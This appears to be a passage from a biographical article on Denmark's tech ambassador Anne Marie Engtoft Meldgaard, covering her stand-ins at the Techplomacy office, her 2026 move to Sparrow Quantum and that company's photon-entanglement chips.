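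Ditte Bjerregaard served as acting ambassador. The OECD's AI website gave her that title in May 2025, in its profile *Ditte Bjerregaard*. The ministry had called Engtoft Meldgaard ambassador in October 2024, and the Singapore conference did so in September 2025, so the acting period probably fell between those dates. According to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, Bjerregaard had been deputy ambassador for two years and had worked mainly on the government's quantum strategy and on setting up the quantum hub. That profile also omits Beijing, which is the best reason to think the office there had closed by the time she took over.

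Engtoft Meldgaard was back in public view as ambassador by the following spring. The Copenhagen documentary festival CPH:DOX, held from 11 to 22 March 2026, included Susanne Kovács's *Techplomacy*, a film about her work. The festival's guest page for her introduced her as Denmark's Tech Ambassador.

### Departure in August 2026

She left the ministry in August 2026, after six years in the post. The ministry's organisation chart of 5 August still listed her as head of Techplomacy, while the chart of 21 August listed Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, 2026). Computerworld reported on 7 September that Engtoft Meldgaard had started at Sparrow Quantum three weeks earlier, which puts her first day around mid-August.

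Henneberg is a career diplomat who has served at Denmark's representation to the EU. She had been acting deputy director of the office and, before that, team leader of the International Quantum Hub, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*. Both people known to have stood in for Engtoft Meldgaard had worked on the hub, which suggests that quantum technology had become central to the office. The ministry may have appointed a permanent successor since August.

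Klynge had left the post for Microsoft, whereas Engtoft Meldgaard chose a Danish company in a field that her office had spent years promoting.

### Sparrow Quantum

Sparrow Quantum grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. It makes semiconductor chips that emit single photons, particles of light that can carry information in quantum computers and secure networks. The company is also developing a chip that emits entangled photons, whose properties are linked, and plans to build its own quantum processors.

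The second product matters because photons barely interact, so engineers have mostly had to entangle them by chance, which takes a lot of extra hardware. In December 2026 the company and its research partners demonstrated a prototype that entangles photons on demand. They estimate that one such device could do the work of 100 to 1,000 conventional sources (Swayne, 2026, *Sparrow Quantum Demonstrates High-Fidelity Spin-Photon Entanglement on Demand*), but the prototype still makes too many errors for a large, reliable quantum computer.

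Soon after becoming chief commercial officer, Engtoft Meldgaard called for more Danish and European investment in quantum technology and warned of foreign takeovers in Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (3 September 2026). The article cited the billions that the United States and Britain had set aside for the field. According to its headline, the company risked an American takeover without state support.

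Her argument is close to the one in the 2024 strategy, in which the ministry wanted European start-ups to grow in Europe. It also bears on the hard case that the strategy left open. Her old office had welcomed American investment from Atom Computing, which is compatible with her argument because a foreign company that opens an office adds jobs and knowledge, while one that buys a local rival may take them away. But her employer would be an obvious candidate for the extra money, and it already has support from the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, to turn its entangled-photon chip into a commercial product.

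Computerworld reported in its September interview that only a handful of Danish companies employed people with quantum skills. She advised their heads of IT to hire someone who could translate between the technology and the business, which she thought would be especially useful in life science, logistics and materials development. She thought banks, defence and healthcare should start preparing now. The advice would also help her company, which needs customers who understand what it sells.

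Sparrow Quantum changed its chief executive soon after Engtoft Meldgaard arrived. Kurt Stokbro was chief executive when he was due to speak at a European summit earlier in 2026, according to the European Innovation Council's *Kurt Stokbro*, but the founder, Peter Lodahl, had taken over by 2 December. Engtoft Meldgaard probably stayed on. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* page still listed her as chief commercial officer in early December, although the biography on the page was years out of date and described her as Denmark's Tech Ambassador.
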